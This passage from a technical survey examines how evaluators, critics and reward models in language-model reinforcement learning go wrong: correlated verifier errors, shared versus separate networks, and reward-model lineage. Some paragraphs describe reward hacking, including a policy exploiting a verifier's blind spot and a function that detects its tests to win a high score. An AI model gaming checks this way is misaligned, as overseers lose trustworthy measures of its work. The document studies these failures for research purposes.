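The accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, so 50 extra acceptances of wrong functions are offset by 50 fewer rejections of right ones. But the evaluator accepts right functions 80 percentage points more often than wrong ones when errors are independent, and only 36 points more often when they are correlated. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that this gap scales the policy's learning signal when errors are otherwise random. One evaluator can therefore provide a learning signal less than half as strong as another with the same accuracy.

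A published accuracy score can also mislead because it is usually measured on other models' outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that such a score may not hold for the policy's own outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test set has to consist of the generator's own errors, since a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the generator's. The 60% in the table is invented, but *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

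Optimisation makes this worse, because training applies the same evaluator repeatedly. Suppose the policy stops writing any function that the evaluator rejects. The 40 wrong functions that the evaluator caught disappear, the 60 that it accepted remain, and its catch rate on the policy's errors drops from 40% to zero although its weights haven't changed. If the evaluator's mistakes were drawn at random on each pass, as in the independent case, a second pass would reduce the share of wrong functions from 1.2% to about 0.1%.

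Whether the wrong share then grows depends on what the policy finds easiest to learn. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the condition for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in weight space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The wrong share grows exactly when

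(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The dot product is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. The term with q is never negative, and it grows as accepted errors become more common. Correlated error raises q at the start of the run, and this starting value can decide whether correctness rises or falls. In one of their simulations, correctness improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

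A low initial error rate does not guarantee safety either. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a verifier that accepted wrong numbers both above and below the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced worse training, probably because its errors all pushed the policy in the same direction.

A policy and an evaluator with identical weights can still make different mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a model checking finished work can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim, and look up evidence that the attempts left out. If the coding model runs a stress test before it grades a function, its verdict depends on the test results as well as the knowledge it used to write the function.

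### Partial remedies

The simplest way to interrupt the feedback is to score with a *delayed copy*, an earlier checkpoint of the policy that engineers replace periodically. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a chemistry model. For example, one copy learns to describe a molecule, and the other scores each description by how probable it makes the original molecule. The scorer stays fixed during a round, partly to keep the rewards stable, and both copies start the next round from the improved weights.

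Within a round Δr(z) is zero, but the refresh then passes on all the accumulated changes at once. Engineers can test the new copy before they install it, which they can't do with a live trunk. However, the evaluator lags by up to a round and keeps the policy's blind spots. The delay may also help less than hoped. Zhu and colleagues' shared judge was also a delayed copy, since it labelled a whole round of answers before training changed it, and the 12.8-point fall still occurred.

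A copy that never updates avoids the feedback but learns nothing. When Dash and colleagues used the initial policy as a fixed verifier, the IFEval score ended at 73.83%, compared with 73.89% before training. Freezing is also not always more stable. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which the policy exploited a frozen scorer of its own confidence near step 100, while the live version remained stable for the full 150 steps. However, live versions collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

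Engineers can also give the evaluator *separate weights after a common start*. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) starts each reward model from the fine-tuned policy's trunk, then keeps training the reward model's own parameters on new comparisons. This removes the feedback and avoids the interference between policy and evaluator losses that can occur in a shared trunk. However, the reward model no longer gets new features automatically from the policy. It has to learn each new distinction from its own data, so it may again lack a concept it needs. Engineers must also store and train a second large network. Because the two models start from the same trunk, they share any blind spots from pretraining.

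Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the weights shared but halving the part of each policy update that would alter the judge's verdicts on a small set of test answers. For the 3B model, this raised final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting point. The method weakens good changes to the judge as well as bad ones, so the 8B judge reached 89.9% agreement instead of 91.1%.

None of these measures does much about correlated error. The natural choice for that is an *evaluator of another lineage*. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the greatest potential gains when models checked answers from a different family. In experiments by Dash and colleagues, IFEval scores reached 82% to 84% after 200 steps when OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models replaced the initial policy as verifier. Those verifiers were also stronger models, so the difference in lineage may explain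 little of the result.

Separating the evaluator from the policy gives up the shared representation, so the evaluator may again lack the policy's newest concepts. Adding more evaluators from the policy's own family is no substitute for this separation. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves that a family of critics with a common blind spot cannot push the error rate below a floor. If 10% of functions are wrong and 60% of those fall in the blind spot, the floor is 6%, however many critics vote.

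An *outside label source*, such as human review or a reliable test, can correct both problems. Moya and colleagues prove that a verifier's own training record can't in general show which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all right. They trained a small language model on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they used labels from an outside audit of a random quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

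That task had one dominant kind of accepted error, so a random sample was bound to include it. Rarer errors are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully but not when they chose them at random. Labels also have to counteract the feedback for as long as the weights stay shared. Dash and colleagues stabilised their self-judging model with labelled examples, repeated votes and a penalty on excessive approval. After 100 steps, it reached only 77.0% on IFEval, about three points above where it started.

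## Actor-critic experiments: one network or two

Researchers were training a policy and its critic on one network, and debating whether they should, well before anyone trained a chat model on human preferences. Their papers call the policy the *actor* and call methods that train it together with the critic *actor-critic* methods. Most of the early experiments use board games, simulated robots or video games, where the reward comes from the game or simulator.

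### Two losses on one trunk

In a shared actor-critic, one head on the trunk gives a probability for each action and the other forecasts the reward still to come. Training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_policy + c·L_value

Lowering L_policy makes an action more likely if it earned more than the critic forecast. L_value is the squared error of the forecast, and the engineer chooses the coefficient c, which sets how much that error counts. (PPO often adds a third term that rewards randomness in the policy.)

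Each head learns only from its own loss, but both losses reach the trunk. If g_π and g_V are the gradients of L_policy and L_value with respect to the trunk's weights, each step moves the trunk against g_π + c·g_V. Suppose the trunk has two weights, with g_π = (2, 1) and g_V = (−3, 1). Their dot product is −5, so a step that helps one loss hurts the other. For a small step of size η, the losses change by about

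ΔL_policy = −η(5 − 5c)

ΔL_value = −η(10c − 5)

The forecasts and the policy both improve only when c is between 0.5 and 1. At c = 0.5 the forecasts don't improve, and at c = 1 the policy doesn't. At c = 2 the policy gets worse with every step, even though the sum still includes its gradient. If the dot product were positive, any positive c would improve both.

*Mix and Mask Actor-Critic Methods* (Huh, 2021) describes two separate problems with sharing a network: the policy and value objectives can interfere with each other, and one can dominate. Which one dominates depends partly on the scale of the rewards. If all of a game's rewards are multiplied by ten, the critic's forecast errors also grow tenfold and its squared loss a hundredfold, so a loss coefficient that suited the old scale no longer suits the new one. The right balance can also shift during training, because the two losses shrink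 at different speeds.

Engineers can avoid the conflict and still share the trunk by blocking the value gradient where it enters the trunk. The value head then reads the policy's features without changing them, as in the theory of a linear head on a trunk trained for another objective. The drawback is that the critic can use only the features that the policy's training produces.

Separate networks may also end up more similar than expected. Huh compared the policy's hidden activations with the critic's before and after training 100 models to balance a pole on a moving cart. The activations became more similar in separate networks, especially in the middle layers, but less similar in the layers after a shared trunk. The cart's state consists of only four numbers, though, so the two networks had little opportunity to develop different concepts.

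### From Go to generated video games

The best-known result in favour of one network comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. Its network took a board position and produced both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner, and its training weighted the two losses equally. To test the combined design, they trained four networks on the same stored games from an earlier run. Two used a shared trunk for both outputs and two used separate trunks, and each pair included an older convolutional architecture and a newer residual one.

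Joining the trunks made the program slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners, and it raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, a lead that should win about 97% of games. Silver and colleagues attributed part of the gain to speed, since running one network instead of two leaves more time for search. They thought the more important reason was that two objectives push the trunk towards features with more than one use. But the training games were fixed, so the comparison did not test whether a shared trunk helps a critic follow a policy that keeps changing.

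Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google got a different result in 2020, when they trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Separate networks did better on four of the five tasks. The inputs may explain some of the difference. A Go board takes a lot of interpretation, and both heads need the result. A simulated robot gets its joint angles and speeds directly, so a shared trunk saves less work and the interference matters more by comparison.

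Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, also in 2020, tried to keep the benefits of sharing without the constant interference. Their method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the policy and the critic train on separate networks, much as in ordinary PPO. This continues for several rounds of data collection, 32 by default, and the algorithm stores all the data.
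2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the policy's own trunk learns to predict the stored returns, and its gradient changes the trunk. A penalty keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were before the phase began. The separate critic also gets more training on the stored data.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the auxiliary loss, averaged over the stored data, as

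L_aux = (V_aux − V_target)² + β·KL(π_old ‖ π)

where V_aux is the extra head's forecast and β sets how strictly the policy must keep its old behaviour. The trunk can therefore take on features that help with forecasting while the policy goes on acting almost exactly as before. There is also a version with one network, which blocks the value gradient during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase.

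PPG learned from fewer samples than PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Cobbe and colleagues credited the absence of interference, and also that the critic can train on each sample more times than the policy can before overfitting. However, PPG moves knowledge from the evaluator to the policy, whereas updating a lagging evaluator requires moving knowledge from the policy to the evaluator. In the two-network version, the critic never receives the policy's features and keeps up with the policy by training on new returns.

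In 2021 Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus argued that features learned for predicting value can harm a policy. Suppose two levels of a game open with the same obstacle, but one level is much longer. The agent should jump in both, but the remaining reward differs. To predict that reward, the critic has to recognise the level, perhaps from the background colour. If the policy shares a trunk with the critic, it can use that feature too, and may learn when to jump against each familiar background instead of learning to look at the obstacle. It then fails on levels it hasn't seen. In agents with a shared trunk, Raileanu and Fergus found that higher value error went along with better generalisation, which suggests that features that are good for predicting value aren't necessarily good for acting.

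### What separate networks learn

PPG improves the policy by adding value information to its trunk, while Raileanu and Fergus improve it by keeping such information out. To explain how both could work, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, PPG and a close relative of PPG on Procgen, with and without a shared trunk, and measured what information the resulting representations contained.

Their measure was mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. They took transitions from the agents' games at the end of training, passed the observations through each trunk, and estimated the information with a method based on the distances between neighbouring points. For PPO, separating the networks changed the information in each representation as follows, compared with the shared trunk:

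| What the representation helps to identify | Policy's own representation | Critic's own representation |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations follow one another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's representation gained a lot of information about how the game unfolds and lost about half of its information about actions. The policy's representation changed in the opposite way, and almost stopped encoding which situation follows which. The same specialisation appeared with all three algorithms.

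An example from Garcin and colleagues shows why this happens. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct decision. With five parts left, a perfect policy will earn 5 whether the next part is good or defective, so the two situations are the same for forecasting but need opposite actions. A good part needs the same action whether five parts are left or two, but the policy will earn 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

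The most compact representation for the policy therefore records only whether to accept the part, and the most compact one for the critic records only the value. An agent couldn't act well from the critic's representation, because it doesn't distinguish good parts from defective ones. At best, the agent could reject every part to keep the episode from ending early. The critic's training objective itself causes this concept to be missing, so more training on the same objective would not restore it. Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared trunk will therefore generally not be optimal for both heads. However, their definition of an optimal representation requires it to be as compact as possible, and real trunks are never this compact. A trunk with enough capacity could hold both sets of features, while one with limited capacity may lose something the policy needs.

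More capacity did not solve the problem in their experiments. They varied PPO's size from 0.6 million to 4.8 million parameters and found that a separated model outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of two networks. But language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger and start from pretraining, so they may have much more room for features that both heads can use.

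Garcin and colleagues also connect the level information to generalisation with a bound. If the agent trains on |L| levels, and the value of any state lies between −D/2 and D/2, then

average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D²·I(Z_A;L) / |L|)

Here Z_A is the policy's representation, and I(Z_A;L) is the information it holds about which level the agent is in. Quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound, and the 20% drop in the table lowers it by about 11%. The bound only limits the size of the gap, so the actual gap may shrink by more or less than the bound does. Separated PPO did score better than shared PPO, both on its training levels and on new ones.

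The kind of value information that reaches the policy seems to explain the conflict between PPG and Raileanu and Fergus. Some of this information is specific to one level, such as the level's length, while some applies across levels, such as the danger of a nearby enemy. PPG performs its value updates on a much larger and more varied batch than PPO does, because it has stored many rounds of data. Garcin and colleagues varied the size of this batch and found that the policy's value information and its score rose only when the batch was large and diverse. They infer that such batches favour information that applies across levels. Results with other training objectives fitted this explanation fairly well. Data augmentation, which alters the images to make them more varied, helped all three algorithms. The MICo objective, which arranges the trunk's features by differences in value, usually made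 the policy worse. Predicting advantages, as Raileanu and Fergus suggested, made no noticeable difference.

In the table, the policy's representation held 37% more value information when the networks were separate, even though separating them removes every direct route for that information into the policy's trunk. The critic still influences the policy through the advantages, so Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The policy might have become better at extracting value information from what it sees, or it might have started visiting situations that contain more of it. To distinguish them, they divided the value information in the representation by the value information in the raw observations. The ratio barely changed, while the observations had become more informative about value, so the critic was influencing what data the agent collected.

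This steering affects exploration, usually for the worse. Some objectives that made the critic's forecasts more accurate also lowered the policy's scores, because the agent spent its time in places that suited the critic. The steering also means that separate weights do not fully isolate a policy from its evaluator. They stop a policy update from directly changing the evaluator's scores, but the evaluator still shapes the policy's experience and then trains on it.

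### Concepts that only the evaluator needs

The argument for sharing assumes that the policy's concepts are richer than the critic's. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) shows a common situation in which the critic needs a distinction that the policy can do without. Liu, Meng and colleagues train one policy across many versions of an environment, such as different levels or terrains. Engineers normally give such a policy one critic, which has to make the same forecast for situations that look alike but have different values in different versions.

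In one of their small examples there are three actions and two environments. The actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is always best. If the policy chooses at random, the average reward is 0.8 in the easy environment, 0.2 in the hard one and 0.5 overall. Subtracting the forecast from the reward gives these advantages:

| Environment and action | Reward | Advantage with one forecast for both | Advantage with a forecast per environment |
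|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, best action | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Easy, worst action | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hard, best action | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hard, worst action | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With a single forecast, training reinforces the worst action in the easy environment and discourages the best action in the hard one. These errors cancel on average, since the best action has a mean advantage of +0.2 across the two environments in both columns. Liu and colleagues prove that both versions eventually reach the same best policy. But training takes one sample at a time, so the two versions can follow very different paths within any realistic amount of training.

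The proposed remedy is to tell only the critic which environment it is in. On a simulated two-legged walker, this raised the average return on unseen terrain from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and to 190.4 with another. Across all 16 Procgen games, the same change improved the combined score on unseen levels by 21.2% and 40.8%. The larger gain came from a critic with a separate head for each environment.

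A coding model could have the same problem. The opening lines of a function might have a 90% chance of passing in a project with lax tests and a 40% chance in one with strict tests, even though the right way to continue is the same. Sharing a trunk with the policy can supply an evaluator with concepts, but it can also leave out ones the evaluator needs. A policy that generalises well may have no feature for how strict the tests are, and a critic that reads only the policy's features then can't take strictness into account.

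### Critics for language models

PPO for language models normally uses a separate critic, which nearly always starts with the same weights as another model in the pipeline. This raises the question of whether the starting weights matter.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of initializing the critic for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They started it either from the reward model, which was their usual practice, or from the supervised model that the policy also started from, with a new random value head. The runs converged to similar results and differed mainly in how stable they were early on. In another run, they trained the critic alone until its error was close to zero before updating the policy, which made training steadier. Both starting models descended from the same Chinese version of LLaMA, so the comparison doesn't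 show what happens when the critic and policy come from unrelated models. Within that family, starting from the policy's own checkpoint gave the critic no lasting advantage, apparently because it could learn what it needed from the rewards in either case.

By 2026 researchers were paying more attention to how quickly a critic can keep up with its policy. In their mathematics experiments for *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) started the policy and the critic from the same fine-tuned model. Although the two began with identical trunks, the critic could not track the policy accurately with one update per policy update. Giving it two largely fixed the lag. Their full method scored 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 27.0% for a version of GRPO with the same stabilising technique. It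 also became part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Hou and colleagues also noticed that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mostly in the attention layers, which determine how tokens use information from one another. They froze those layers in the critic, and performance fell when they trained the whole critic instead. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses the same method, with a second copy of the policy as its critic, and freezes the policy for the first ten steps so that the critic can catch up. If the policy and critic shared a trunk, gradients this unequal could easily let the forecasting loss dominate the trunk's training unless the coefficient c were small.

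Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, avoid that conflict by using the policy's activations without training them. The policy writes two answers to each problem, and a linear probe predicts the average reward the policy will get on that problem. The probe's inputs are activations from one layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the problem and of the reasoning, and three measures of the model's uncertainty. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs, and re-fitting it at every step on recent answers takes almost no compute.

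The method uses two answers because a forecast that depends on an answer's own content can introduce bias by canceling part of the signal about that answer. Each answer's forecast therefore comes from the activations for the other. When Choi and colleagues dropped this precaution, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7. A full-sized separate critic reached 49.3, so the probe did about as well with less compute. In an earlier test on stored answers, the probe often predicted rewards better than a separate critic, though that critic was not given the reasoning or the uncertainty measures.

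Choi and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy did not decline as the policy changed. They checked every 40 steps by comparing its predictions with the average reward from eight fresh answers to each validation problem. This result is the clearest success for a shared representation in these experiments. Frequent re-fitting may have corrected for changes in the features, or the features may have hardly changed. Testing a probe that was fitted once and never updated would distinguish these explanations. All the rewards came from automatic checkers, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with the noisier scores of a generative judge.

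Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, go furthest in sharing, using the same weights for the policy and the critic. Their model writes mathematical proofs and, with a different prompt, reads a partial proof and estimates its chance of success from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Training alternates between the two tasks, with a separate learning rate for each. Once the critic has proved reliable on a problem, the policy writes only another 10,000 tokens and the critic's forecast replaces the final reward, whereas most methods use a critic only as a baseline and still wait for that reward.

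On a set of olympiad problems, the method passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less compute for text generation, and went on to reach 20.57%. This depended on using the critic selectively. The critic takes over on a problem only if its recent error is low overall and even lower on that problem, and if the policy has solved the problem at least once. When Wen and colleagues kept the overall error test but dropped the one for each problem, the score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% between steps 30 and 40. A comparable run with both tests had reached 15.33% by step 40, while using the critic on only 18% of problems. Sharing weights evidently didn't make the critic accurate on all problems at once. The ablations also varied text length and the choice of stored proofs, but not the sharing itself, so the gain can only be credited to the method as a whole.

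Giving the critic a reference solution also helped. Wen and colleagues gave the critic a correct proof when they had one, and its error fell at every checkpoint they tested. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) gave the reference answer to a separate critic but not to the policy. The critic's forecasts improved and the training reward rose faster, but on a small dataset the score on held-out problems peaked sooner and then declined. As with Liu and colleagues' environment labels, the benefit came from information that the policy did not have.

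### Fresh rewards and fixed labels

How well a critic keeps up depends heavily on its training target, and Qi and colleagues found a problem with a common one. Many critics learn from a blend of the final reward and their own later forecasts, weighted by a parameter λ. At the common setting of λ = 0.99, the final reward's weight in the target is 0.99 raised to the number of tokens remaining. That is 37% at 100 tokens from the end but only about 0.004% at 1,000, so early in a long answer the critic learns almost entirely to match its own later forecasts.

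In Qi and colleagues' test, the critic soon appeared to explain nearly all the variation in its targets while the policy's training remained unstable. When they used the observed reward as the target throughout, the critic's apparent accuracy dropped to a believable level and training improved. So a critic can be wrong about the rewards even when its trunk is current, it is updated constantly and its statistics are excellent.

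The same danger applies to Wen and colleagues' critic on problems where its forecasts have replaced real scores, because its targets there are averages of its own forecasts. They therefore have the policy finish its proofs on a quarter of those problems, and they record the real scores. Without these checks, the run was a little less stable and peaked at 18.66%.

Observed rewards correct a critic the way new labels would correct a reward model. Suppose the policy's trunk acquires a feature for functions that fail when several callers use them at once, and the value head happens to add 0.3 to its forecast for them when it should subtract 0.4. The next batch contains such functions and their stress-test results, so training on the squared loss reduces the error. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, the initial 0.7 falls below 0.09 after twenty updates. A reward model's head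 on the same trunk could start with the same 0.3 bonus, and fixed labels that contain no information about the feature would never correct it.

A critic's success on a shared trunk is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would stay current on one. The critic had both the shared features and new rewards, and Zheng and colleagues' comparison of starting points suggests that much of its success came from the rewards.

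The rewards also have to be right, since a critic trained on an outdated reward model's scores learns that model's errors. For example, the reward model might give 0.8 to a worthless function that detects its tests, while an ordinary attempt averages 0.3. After enough examples, the critic predicts 0.8 as soon as the policy starts looking for the test files. The tokens that begin the search then get an advantage of about 0.5, long before the function is finished. A critic that predicted the flawed scores accurately would therefore help the policy learn the cheat faster.

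In Zheng and colleagues' basic PPO runs, the losses settled and the reward model's scores rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers any better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. The rewards in Wen and colleagues' experiment also came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded the training proofs without seeing a reference solution, so their critic's measured error is its error in predicting that model's grades.

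Critic experiments may also overstate how quickly a reward model goes out of date. A critic predicts what the current policy will achieve, so its target moves whenever the policy improves. An opening that leads to a working function 30% of the time this week may do so 60% of the time next week, even if the trunk's features don't change. The quality of a finished function stays the same as the policy improves. Hou and colleagues' critic needed two updates for every policy update, but part of that need came from the moving target, and a reward model on the same trunk might go out of date much more slowly.

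## Reward models built from the policy's checkpoint

A critic can keep up with its policy largely because it keeps receiving new rewards, but a reward model has only the labels people gave it. Any benefit a reward model gets from sharing an origin with the policy must therefore come from its initial weights. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes starting from the policy's supervised checkpoint as now normal practice.

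### An early attempt at a shared network

The practice goes back at least to OpenAI's early work on human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four outputs each time. The policy and the reward model started from the same language model but had separate weights from then on.

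Ziegler and colleagues had wanted to use one network with several heads. They hoped that the policy's training would also improve the reward model, and that the reward model would then stay too strong for the policy to exploit. After several attempts they could not make this work. They blamed the amounts of data, which were at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. (An episode is one prompt with one answer.)

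The settings for the separate networks show how large the imbalance was. For summaries, the policy trained on batches of 512 episodes with four updates per batch, about 15,600 updates in all. One pass through 60,000 labels in batches of 32 takes only 1,875 updates. With the same batch sizes, a shared trunk would therefore get about eight updates from the policy's loss for every one from new labels. If engineers accepted that ratio, the policy's training could overwrite the features that the reward head needed. If they paired every policy update with a batch of labels, they would use each label about eight times, and the network would start to memorise the comparisons.

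Ziegler and colleagues instead kept the reward model current by collecting labels for the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new random head and trained for one pass through all the labels collected so far. The reward model therefore never received any features that the policy had learned during reinforcement learning, and it learned about the newer outputs only from the labels.

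The fresh labels seem to have helped with summaries. In the paper's results table, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts. On the two style tasks, they preferred it 50% and 52% of the time, which is no real difference. The 64% is uncertain because human labels made repeating a run expensive. In the same table, labellers preferred a policy trained with 60,000 labels to one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts.

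The reward model also learned the labellers' shortcuts from the fresh labels. By the end of training, the policy was copying 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. A better trunk could not have corrected this, because the labels favoured copying.

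### Seventeen reward models for one policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a reward model's origin matters. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts that test reward models on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues then checked whether a high score predicts a reward model's usefulness.

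The first experiment used *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, without any change to either model's weights. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose one answer per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

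Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models in separate runs. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The results fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu checkpoints, with labels on the same kind of prompts as PPO used | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
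| Two built from Tulu, with labels only on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Tulu and deliberately made bad with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their numbers are not comparable with each other.)

The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers, but PPO with them raised the policy's score by only 0.4, 1.7 and 2.3 points. The nine good Tulu-based models raised it by 5.4 to 6.6. One of the deliberately bad reward models did as well as the best Llama-based one.

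Differences in data or settings do not explain the gap. With reward models trained on the larger data mixture for one pass at the same learning rate, the policy scored 54.5 and 55.8 using the two built from Llama and 60.4 using the one built from Tulu. With the smaller mixture, it scored 56.4 using the reward model built from Llama and 59.5 and 60.3 using the two built from Tulu. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should have the same lineage as the policy, and they advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's recipe to their own checkpoint. But their evidence comes from one policy and three runs with a single alternative starting model.

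### Why lag is a poor explanation

This result probably doesn't show that a common lineage fixes ontological lag. That would mean the Llama-based reward models lacked some of the policy's concepts that the Tulu-based ones had from the start, which the details of the experiment make unlikely.

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B Base. If Byrnes is right that most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, the two should share nearly all their concepts. Malik and colleagues also used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO, so they never tried a reward model from a very distant lineage.

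The best-of-16 results are stronger evidence that the Llama-based reward models did not lack relevant concepts when PPO began. PPO started from the same Tulu checkpoint that wrote the best-of-16 answers, and the Llama-based reward models chose better answers from it than any Tulu-based one did. If their trunks had failed to represent what made Tulu's answers right or wrong, they should have chosen worse ones.

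A gap might still have opened during training, but all 17 reward models were frozen, so the Tulu-based ones had no access to what the policy learned later either. Lag could explain the result only if the old Tulu features already captured the policy's new distinctions and the Llama features didn't, which nobody has tested. The heads are unlikely to have misread their trunks' features, because each head was trained on its own trunk and neither changed during PPO.

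Two of the nine good reward models started from a later Tulu checkpoint, which had already been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. If concepts from later in training were valuable, these two should have produced better policies. Their policies scored 59.8 and 59.9, slightly below the 60.4 reached with a reward model built from the earlier checkpoint on the same data. However, all the good reward models led to scores near 60, so a ceiling on what PPO could achieve here might have hidden a small benefit.

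### What else could explain the gap

Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer gets the top score. In PPO, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, since a policy learns slowly from scores that are bunched together. Razin and colleagues measure how widely the scores spread with the *reward variance*, which for a given prompt is

Var[r(y)] = ½·E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. Suppose the coding model writes four functions, and a reward model ranks them perfectly with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The variance is 0.000125. A second reward model swaps the middle two and gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, for a variance of 0.05. Both would choose the same function in best-of-4 selection, but the less accurate one has 400 times the variance.

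Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to raise its reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales with the inverse cube root of the variance so, all else equal, a variance 400 times smaller makes the bound about seven times larger.

The variance depends on the policy too. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to functions that lock the customer records and 0 to all others. If a policy locks the records half the time, the variance is 0.25. If it locks them once in a thousand attempts, the variance is about 0.001, and the policy gets almost no signal from the same reward model. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per output, that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy they train.

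One set of experiments compared five reward models built from the policy's own supervised checkpoint, a version of Pythia-2.8B. The models differed only in the labelled answers used to train them. When the policy had written all of those answers, the reward variance was 0.630. When other models had written all of them, it was 0.314, and accuracy on the policy's own answers fell from 66.0% to 58.7%. A common starting checkpoint therefore does not determine how well a reward model trains the policy. Another reward model, with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, raised the true reward (as scored by ArmoRM, also a learned model) more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across these runs and one that used the true reward directly, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

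Low variance would explain the *RewardBench 2* result if the Llama-based reward models gave most of Tulu's answers similar scores. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with the coefficient on the drift penalty lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, which makes every reward about 1.5 times larger relative to the penalty. The gap remained, so a small difference in scale was not the cause, but a large difference in variance still could be. Engineers could test for one by comparing the spread of the 17 models' scores on the stored best-of-16 answers.

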